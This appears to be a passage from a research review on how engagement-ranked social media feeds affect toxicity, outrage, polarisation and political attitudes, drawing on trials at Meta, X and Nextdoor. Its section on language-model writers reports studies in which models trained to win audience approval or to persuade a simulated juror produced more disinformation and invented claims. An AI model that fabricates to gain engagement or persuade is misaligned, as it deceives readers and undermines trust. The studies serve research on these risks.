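The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, possibly in part because people can't reply angrily to an insult they never saw.

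A fall in toxic behaviour can also have a duller cause. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, an analysis of another large experiment, splits the number of toxic posts a person shares into three parts:

toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per post viewed × chance that a shared post is toxic

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that toxic sharing in that experiment fell mostly because people viewed fewer posts, and less because the posts they shared were less likely to be toxic. People can therefore share less toxic content without becoming more civil.

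Evidence from Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, suggests otherwise. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users. The first filter relied on users' reports to hide comments. The second, which ran in 2023 and 2024, used a classifier to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. Filtering changed what people saw, but it did not draw more people into conversations, reduce the writing of offensive posts or change how much people used the network.

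The Nextdoor trials had about 270 times as many participants as the browser experiment, so they should have been able to detect much smaller effects. But the two sets of results may not contradict each other. If offensive posts are rare on Nextdoor, the filter had little to remove, and the average user's feed would have changed much less than a feed that lost one item in fifteen. Quarrels between neighbours may also be less engaging than national politics. There is little evidence yet for either explanation, so it would be unwise to assume that toxicity raises engagement on every network.

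How much engagement a platform loses by removing hostile posts may also depend on what replaces them. Stray and colleagues tested five algorithms that promoted or added more constructive material, only one of which also demoted toxic posts. On average across the five, active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X, so hostility is evidently not the only thing that keeps people there.

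### Reacting without approving

People reply to posts to agree, but also to correct, mock or insult the author. Someone who spends an evening arguing under a politician's posts may leave as many replies as a devoted supporter. If the model learns only that this person replies to this politician, it will predict more replies and rank the politician's next post higher.

Emoji reactions show readers' feelings more clearly than reply counts do, yet for years Facebook gave the angry face the same weight as the heart. Rathje and colleagues found that anger was the most common emoji reaction in seven of the eight datasets they examined. They also cite a New York Times report that Facebook's internal research found higher engagement with posts users rated "bad for the world". When the company tested ranking such posts lower, engagement fell, and it decided not to adopt the change.

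Epstein and colleagues studied this mismatch on X. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts the person follows. A language model trained on human ratings then labelled the values each post expressed.

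The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and examined which ones X was more likely to promote into "For You". Posts from strangers, which complicated the Twitter audit, therefore can't explain the result.

For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values: how much the person cared about each one, and how strongly X promoted posts that expressed it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that they were reversed. The average correlation was −0.15, so X slightly favoured posts expressing values that people said they cared less about. The accounts people followed matched their values better, at 0.30. X tended to promote posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and preserving tradition, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

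The researchers made the same comparison for the posts that participants reacted to in the next 24 hours.

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, so Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* is wrong to say that users engage more with posts they disagree with. Only replies didn't follow this pattern. They made up 6.8% of reactions, but X gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, particularly for Democrats, in which a user argues with a post, X predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more of these, and the user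 argues again.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had only 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies from both parties together. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

The gap between the parties is better established, since it appeared again in a second study that the researchers had planned in advance. In that study, the figure for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The cause of the gap is unclear. Democrats and Republicans followed accounts that matched their values equally well, so their choice of accounts does not explain it. Posts that were popular across X fitted Republicans' values better, which may have influenced what the algorithm learned. Democrats may also be more willing to reply to posts they dislike.

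A clash of values is also different from hostility. A gentle post praising tradition counts as a mismatch for a reader who ranks tradition last, and a vicious post about polluters may match an environmentalist's values. The 404 Media headline *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) overstates the findings, because the researchers did not measure rage.

The best support for the loop is a response to that article by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier's statement is the only evidence for the size of that reduction. The boost is probably the one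 in the August code for users who follow each other, which adds 15 points to the reply weight but multiplies it by four rather than 15.

### When more time leaves the reader worse off

People often regret time that they chose to spend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) modelled this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Users in their model have an impulsive side, which responds only to the next post, and a reflective side, which weighs further reading against other uses of the time. When a post appeals to impulse, users keep scrolling even if they would stop on reflection. The platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour, so it may mistake a visit that a user couldn't break off for one that the user valued.

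A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone opens a feed that contains a limited supply of good posts. Each minute with those posts is worth a few points to the person on reflection, compared with whatever else they would be doing. Once the good posts run out, every further minute costs them 1 point. A calm feed lets them leave at that moment. A provocative feed has a probability p of drawing them into another minute, and the same probability again after each extra minute. The average number of extra minutes is

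p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, this comes to 19 minutes.

| Feed | Good minutes | Value of each | p | Average visit | Net value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 minutes | 30 |
| Calm, with more good posts | 20 | 3 | 0 | 20 minutes | 60 |
| Provocative | 10 | 2 | 0.95 | 29 minutes | 20 − 19 = 1 |

A company that maximises time spent will choose the provocative feed, which is the worst of the three for the reader. Time spent correctly ranks the second calm feed above the first, but it fails as a measure when people stay for different reasons.

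There is a limit to how far a company can push this. If p rises to 0.96, the average visit has 24 wasted minutes and a net value of −4. A reader who expects this will delete the app, and the company will lose the whole visit. Whether people return over months is therefore a better sign of value than how long they stay today, though it is still imperfect, because people may overestimate their self-control or keep returning because their friends are there.

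The browser experiment fits the model fairly well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, which suggested that toxicity makes people curious and that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare. Curiosity could easily act like the pull in the example, since the first lines of a quarrel make a reader want to know how it ends. The fall in time spent can't confirm this by itself, because time would also have fallen if participants had enjoyed the toxic posts and missed them.

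### When anger is worth reading

Some people reply to hostile posts for reasons they would defend on reflection. Someone who cares about nature and argues with a post mocking climate policy is acting on their values, but Epstein and colleagues' method counts the post as a mismatch. Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that many people may want to engage across political lines, a wish that the 19 values may not capture. He also warned that a feed built only on users' values could become an echo chamber.

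People don't necessarily enjoy a more constructive feed. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues reported slightly worse experiences with the altered feeds than with the platforms' own. That result is an average across five quite different algorithms, including one that added news, so the loss of hostile posts may not be the reason. The result still counts against the idea that users want platforms to remove conflict. However, users in the Twitter audit did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

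Anger also has political uses. Burton and colleagues doubt the statistics but accept that moral language can give people a shared identity and guide ethical behaviour. Rathje and colleagues note that going viral can help a social movement succeed. In the 2017 study, the negative words that spread on climate change often appeared in posts about environmental harm, a reasonable thing to be upset about. People who want an injustice corrected usually have to get strangers to notice it first, and an angry post may do this better than a measured one.

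Deciding what a platform should demote is hard. A tenant's furious account of a negligent landlord and a stranger's abuse of that tenant may both contain insults and draw hundreds of replies. A formula that counts only predicted replies and viewing time could easily give them the same score.

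## Does the feed change what people write?

People who post on a social network can see how many likes, shares and replies each post gets. If their angry posts get more of these than their calm ones, they may learn to write more angry posts. An engagement-based feed could speed up this learning by showing the angry posts to more people.

### Learning from likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning on Twitter. They collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half of the users were politically engaged and had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half were less politically engaged and had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

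The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, and a wish to blame or punish someone. They then tested whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares. The analysis adjusted for each user's followers, how often they tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how many likes and shares their other tweets got. The last adjustment matters because people tweet more of everything when they get more likes.

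When the feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller among people who had used Twitter for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already adapted, in which case the study missed the period when people learn most. That is plausible, but long-standing users may also care less about likes.

In reinforcement learning theory, people respond to rewards that differ from what they expected. The researchers therefore compared each day's feedback with the average of the previous seven days. Unusually good feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, while unusually bad feedback predicted less outrage only in the more political group. Feedback affected negative tweets in general less than it affected outrage, and had no clear effect on them in the less political group, so a general bad mood is less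 likely to explain the results.

Likes on one day could still predict outrage on the next without causing it. A scandal that unfolds over a week may bring an activist many likes on Monday and a new reason for outrage on Tuesday. The results held when the researchers allowed for events that affected everyone on a given day, but some events matter only to some users. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter help with this problem because the researchers controlled the feedback. Positive feedback made people more likely to express outrage. This is good evidence that feedback can cause outrage, but a mock website can't show how large the effect is among friends and followers.

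Likes also exist on networks with a chronological feed, and Brady and colleagues did not vary the ranking. A rough calculation from their estimate suggests that if a ranking algorithm doubled both the audience and the likes for someone's outraged tweets, that person would express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small but could add up if it continued for years. The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in participants' own posting, but it was far too imprecise to detect an effect this small. It also changed only the feeds that participants read, leaving the audience for their own posts much as it was.

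### A model of ranking and sharing

A ranking that rewards likes and shares also gives the most active users influence over what everyone else reads. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model this process mathematically in *Ranking for engagement*. Users in the model want to learn a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine.

1. **Signals.** Each user starts with a private signal, which is an imperfect impression of the answer. A fixed set of news items also carries signals. Both sets of signals follow bell curves centred on the truth, so most are fairly accurate and a few are far off.
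2. **Clicks.** Users can tell from a headline only which side an item takes. Most prefer items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.
3. **Highlights.** After clicking, users see exactly where the item stands and may "highlight" it, which represents a like or share. They do so only if the item is within half a standard deviation of their own view and they are the active type of user. People with more extreme views are more likely to be active.
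4. **Ranking.** A click adds 1 point to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The Greek letter η (eta) is the extra weight that the platform gives to highlights. The platform puts the items with the most points at the top, and the next user arrives.

In the simplest version, the probability that a user is active is

p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the distance between the user's view and the centre, in standard deviations. The probability is zero for someone at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

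These formulas determine how many points an item earns from an average click. The figures below leave out users' preference for their own side.

| Position of the item | Clicks that lead to a highlight | Points per click if η = 0 | If η = 10 | If η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the truth | 1.5% | 1 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 standard deviations away | 8.9% | 1 | 1.89 | 9.9 |
| 3 standard deviations away | 0.6% | 1 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

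When the platform ignores highlights, every click counts the same. As the weight on highlights (η) rises, clearly partisan items move ahead of accurate ones because they have many readers who are keen to highlight. Their higher position brings them more clicks and therefore more highlights, which keeps them near the top. Items on the far fringe do badly because very few people agree with them.

In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation here is the distance between what the two sides click on, and misinformation is the average distance between the items people click on and the truth. Engagement also rose, because the users keenest to highlight found more items they agreed with. Although nobody in the model is trying to mislead or divide anyone, the three rise together because partisan items are the ones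 that attract highlights, and these items are also further from the truth and from the other side.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to highlight, raising η instead reduced polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7, while engagement still rose. Most people's views are close to the truth in this model, so when everyone highlights at the same rate, highlights bring accurate items to the top.

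The assumption is reasonable for politics. The researchers cite a study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the two political extremes shared much of the political news. The study found no such pattern for sport, entertainment or travel. The model therefore predicts that rewarding likes will harm discussion of elections but may help people choose a restaurant.

The model also assumes that people are right on average, so an item far from the centre is also far from the truth. A campaigner who is the first to notice a real hazard doesn't fit this assumption. The researchers say the results may change if the truth is far from the line dividing the two sides.

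The researchers propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable. A flat tax would also discourage likes on films and restaurants, which appear useful in the model, so they mention higher rates for political and health content.

### Facebook's 2018 change in survey data

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 was roughly an increase in η, because it gave more weight to shares and reactions than to clicks. Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to check whether polarisation rose afterwards. They compared the change among people likely to be affected with the change among others over the same period.

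The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews conducted from June 2017 to June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, this share rose about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. Affective polarisation also rose about 0.12 standard deviations more in the internet group. (This figure is based on the paper's table, which gives an increase of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57. The paper's text gives 0.9.) In the United States, the share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other networks, from a base of 19%.

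These comparisons give the model only modest support. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018, close to when the difference between the groups appeared. The results held when the researchers left out interviews from January to March, but the election could have affected the two groups differently for longer than that. The American data come from just six surveys over three and a half years, so it is hard to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel before the change.

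### When authors adapt to a ranking

The model by Germano and colleagues uses a fixed set of news items, so nobody writes new ones in response to the feed. If writers noticed which items received highlights and wrote more like them, partisan items would become more common as well as more prominent.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated authors who adapt in this way to AI search engines instead of social feeds. A language model ranked documents that answered a query. Software identified the features that distinguished the top tenth, and a second model rewrote some of the other documents to match them. The process ran for 20 rounds in each of six subject areas, while a third model rated the documents' quality.

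In all six areas, similarity to the top documents became a poorer guide to quality, with the correlation between the two falling by 0.07 on average. When the researchers instead rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features in three of the areas, the correlation hardly changed in two and fell much less in the third. So adapting to the ranking seems to have caused most of the decline. However, average quality stayed about the same in several areas and improved in one, so authors who adapt to a ranking can make it less informative without making their work worse.

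### When a few people look like the norm

Users also learn from what other people write. Brady and colleagues found that users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and that likes influenced them less. They may have been copying the people around them, although people also choose whom to follow. If users do copy one another, the feed can change what they write by changing whose posts they see.

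Toxicity is not limited to very few users, according to the largest comparison of platforms. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. Extremely toxic users were rare, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but most active users had written at least one toxic comment. This partly contradicts the common view that a small number of accounts write most of the toxic posts.

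But they measured a user's toxicity as the percentage of that user's comments that were toxic. The number of toxic comments a person writes also depends on how much they write, and a small minority on every platform wrote far more than everyone else. So a few people could write nearly all the toxic comments even if most people write one occasionally.

| | People | Posts each per day | Toxic share | Toxic posts per day |
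|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 950 | 1 | 2% | 19 |
| Heavy users | 50 | 20 | 15% | 150 |

Nobody in this example is extremely toxic, and about half of the light users write at least one toxic post within five weeks. Yet the heavy users, who are 5% of the population, write 89% of the toxic posts. About 9% of all posts are toxic. If the ranking doubles the exposure of toxic posts relative to other posts, they make up 16% of what people see. A reader who takes the feed as a fair sample of the population will think that people are toxic in about one post out of six, when a typical person is toxic in one out of fifty.

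The pattern in this example is realistic, because the most frequent posters on Bluesky also wrote more toxic posts on average than other people. But how concentrated toxic posting is on each network depends on how much its heavy users write and how toxic they are. Avalle and colleagues do not report what share of toxic comments came from the most active users.

Readers can misjudge individual posts too. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had just posted a tweet how outraged they felt, and asked others to judge this from the tweets. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the people tweeting reported, especially if they spent a lot of time on social media to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the whole group's outrage and thought hostile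 communication was more normal than it was.

These mistakes could encourage people to write more hostile posts themselves. But in the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement-based feed thought other users were less tolerant of toxic posts, which might have discouraged them from writing any.

### Were they hostile already?

The strongest challenge to all this is that people who are hostile online may be just as hostile elsewhere. Many psychologists have assumed instead that people who are pleasant in person can become unpleasant online. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, argues for example that moral instincts evolved in small groups and that the internet exploits them with outrageous content and endless feeds.

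Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen tested this idea with surveys and experiments in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (2022) and found little support for it. Most people who were hostile in online political discussions were also hostile offline, and many were driven by a desire for status. Bor and Petersen suggest that online discussions feel worse partly because these people's behaviour is more visible there.

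Anonymity also seems to explain less online hostility than people often think. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions. In waves of outrage against public figures or companies, people who used their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. This fits the idea that some people want others to see their hostility.

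Avalle and colleagues used data that go back to 1989 and include Usenet, a network of discussion groups that had no engagement-based feed. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on Perspective.

| Comments | Period | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, politics | 1992–2005 | 8% |
| Usenet, news | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Facebook, news | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| YouTube, news | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Twitter, news | 2020–2022 | 7% |
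| Reddit, news | 2018 | 9% |
| Reddit, science | 2018–2022 | 1% |
| Voat, politics | 2014–2020 | 19% |

Longer conversations were more toxic on almost every platform. But toxicity did not usually rise as a conversation went on, and people did not leave toxic conversations faster than non-toxic ones. The researchers think disagreement between participants is a likely cause.

Toxic discussion therefore doesn't require engagement-based ranking, and there is little sign that people have become much ruder since the 1990s. But the figures can't show what Twitter or Facebook would have been like with a different feed. Modern platforms remove some abusive comments, which could hide an increase caused by ranking. Usenet and Facebook also had very different users, and all the Facebook data predate the 2018 change. The researchers counted what people wrote, so a feed could have shown readers far more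 toxicity than the table suggests.

Bor and Petersen's results also don't rule out an effect from the feed. If hostile people behave the same way online and offline, the internet has not changed their personalities. But a feed can still give them a larger audience, and people who want status have good reason to notice which posts get attention.

Where people post clearly has some influence on how they write. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* compared the same people's posts on Twitter and on Gettr, a smaller network popular with the American right. Their tweets were more toxic. This may have nothing to do with ranking, since they probably met more political opponents on Twitter, but personality alone does not easily explain the difference.

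### Writers that are language models

Language models now write some of the posts competing for attention. Platforms help make this profitable. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand low-quality AI content, reports that TikTok's programme for paying creators requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. A person who writes for an audience may hold back out of honesty or embarrassment, but a company can train a model directly on what the audience prefers.

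In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write text that simulated audiences preferred. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. Twenty simulated users, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the posts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning post. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the users' comments. The researchers did the same with campaign messages for political candidates, and told the models to stay truthful in both tasks.

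GPT-4o then checked the output for problems. The table shows results for text feedback.

| Output with the problem | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts with disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7% | 29.9% |
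| | Llama | 23.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%. That figure is for Qwen alone, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 in a test of 1,024 articles. Qwen's trained version beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons. Llama's social media posts also became slightly more popular after training, but they contained less disinformation. Training a model to appeal to an audience therefore doesn't always make it less truthful.

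Some of the errors were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. The change in campaign messages is closer to the hostility that critics of engagement-based feeds worry about. One message described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution before training, but attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards. Populist rhetoric increased in both models, but only by 2 or 3 percentage points.

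El and Zou tested only the sales pitches from their third task on real people, who chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. The social media results depend on GPT-4o-mini's preferences matching those of human readers, which is doubtful. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which used 1.17 million answers from three platforms, found that language models add evidence and step-by-step reasoning when they try to increase engagement. Real users engaged more with emotional and expressive answers, and slightly less with explicit reasoning. A model trained on real likes might therefore write more emotionally than El and Zou's models.

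*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) comes closer to this, because it trained a model on the most-liked comments under real videos. The model's comments scored about three times as high for expected engagement as those of a model trained on random comments. But a separate program estimated these scores, so they don't show how viewers would have reacted. A model trained to deny climate change scored lower than one trained to accept it, so the most misleading comments did not have the highest expected engagement.

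An account that learned from its own likes might not become toxic. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all AI agents. Toxic accounts got somewhat more engagement than other accounts, but 80% of them got slightly more on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones. Learning from likes would make these accounts less toxic. The other 20% got far more engagement when they were toxic, so they would learn to be more toxic.

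The effect of training can be much stronger when a model has to change someone's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them only for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. When the juror was sceptical, training increased the models' invented claims from about one per case to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising that their claims were false, so some of these claims were not deliberate lies.

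Logical arguments also helped persuade the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions. The best remedy combined instructions on honest persuasion with a penalty for dishonest methods. Wei and colleagues could apply the penalty because each case came with a fixed list of evidence to check claims against. A social network has no such list for most posts, so penalising invention there would be much harder.

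## What happens to political attitudes when the algorithm is switched off or on?

If an engagement-based feed shapes its readers' politics, the views of people who lose it should come to differ from those of people who keep it. Researchers can test this by moving a random group of users to a reverse-chronological feed and surveying both groups weeks later. Outside academics and Meta jointly ran the largest tests of this kind on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, during the 2020 US presidential election.

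According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their analysis plans before the data were available and had the final say over the text. Meta could not block publication, but some researchers still distrust any study that needs a platform's permission.

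### Three experiments with Meta

The three experiments that changed people's feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so they covered the end of the campaign and the dispute over the election result.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both networks and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

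Facebook's algorithm therefore seems to have promoted uncivil content, as Twitter's did in the 2023 audit, while showing people less political content and less content from unreliable sources. But after up to three months, the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment in which the same project removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds. R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that reshares made up about a quarter of the posts people saw. Without them, people saw much less political news, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Removing reshares did not significantly change polarisation,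 trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. R Street puts the sample at 7,730, which is a third of the number in the project's other Facebook experiments and may count only one of the groups.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the politics of 23,377 participants and of their friends, groups and pages. For a random half of the participants, the researchers ranked all content from like-minded sources lower, including posts unrelated to politics.

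| Average Facebook feed per day | Normal ranking | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 267 | 255 |
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Participants spent about as much time on Facebook as before. When they did see a post from a like-minded source, they were more likely to react to it than people with the normal ranking were. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people with little digital experience, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

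These null results are far more informative than the one from the Bluesky experiment, which could have missed a very large effect on behaviour. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures. For affective polarisation, they calculated that their sample could detect an effect of 0.019, which is smaller than the 0.03 that Stray and colleagues found with their altered feeds in 2024.

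But the experiment barely changed how much hostility people saw. Participants with the normal ranking saw about 8.4 uncivil posts a day, and those in the other group saw about 7.2. Even if insults drive people apart, seeing about one fewer a day is unlikely to have much effect. Political posts also made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook.

### Meta's emergency measures

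Meta was changing its ordinary feed while the academics were using it as their baseline. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, partly by making news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The chronological-feed paper did not mention these changes.

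That paper reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference, so the figure could mislead readers into thinking that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. In a separate dataset of links that people viewed on Facebook, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% around election day and stayed low until early March 2021.

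A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78 without them, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The drop began on 3 November, 40 days into the experiment, and allowing for this gives a gap of about 32%. Facebook's usual algorithm would therefore still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper's 41%.

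The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets that a rating service had given low ratings. A surge of false stories after the election could also have hidden some of the measures' effect. Meta has not published when it made most of the 63 changes, so some may have started before election day.

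The critique matters differently for polarisation. Assignment to the feeds was still random, so the comparison between the two groups was fair, but for much of the experiment the comparison was with a feed that Meta had deliberately calmed. If the ordinary feed is more divisive, the experiment would have understated its effect. The experiment on like-minded sources has this problem to a lesser degree, because both groups had a ranked feed and Meta's calming measures presumably affected both.

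Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat concerned untested alternatives and would not have alerted readers that one of the tested feeds had changed midway. *Science* published the critique in 2024 with an editorial warning that Meta's measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

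### Turning X's algorithm on

All three Meta experiments removed or reduced something in people's feeds. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warned that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects. An experiment on X has since tested the effects of switching a whole feed algorithm on as well as off.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. The researchers did not need X's help because users could already choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them a few dollars to stick to it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used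 their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, 89% were on the correct feed.

When the study began, 3,759 of these people were using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. Random assignment produced four groups, two that kept their feed and two that switched.

| Feed before → feed during the study | Republican issues among policy priorities | Trump investigations "unacceptable" | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
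|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any of the three.

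The individual estimates are imprecise. The 5.5-point effect, for example, has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 points. To limit false positives, the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

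Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change when people switched the algorithm on or off. The researchers' combined measure of the two changed by −0.004 standard deviations when people switched it on. The published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.035 either way, so the experiment rules out anything much larger than the small effect that Stray and colleagues found. X's algorithm apparently made some people's opinions more conservative without making them like the other party any less.

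In the table, the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which are nearly alike. A lasting effect of the algorithm would produce this pattern. Chronological users who spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed ended up close to its regular users, and regular users who spent seven weeks off it still resembled those who stayed on. But the same pattern could appear if the roughly 600 people who stayed on the chronological feed happened to be unusual. The researchers asked about priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they could not check whether the groups had started out equal on these questions. The results held when they adjusted for party, age, education and other traits recorded beforehand. Chance alone would produce an effect on the index this large only about once in 250 experiments.

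### Do the two effects really differ?

Finding that one effect is statistically significant and another is not does not prove that the two effects differ. Suppose switching the algorithm on shifts opinion by 5 points and switching it off shifts opinion back by 3, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the first effect is significant, but the two could easily be the same size.

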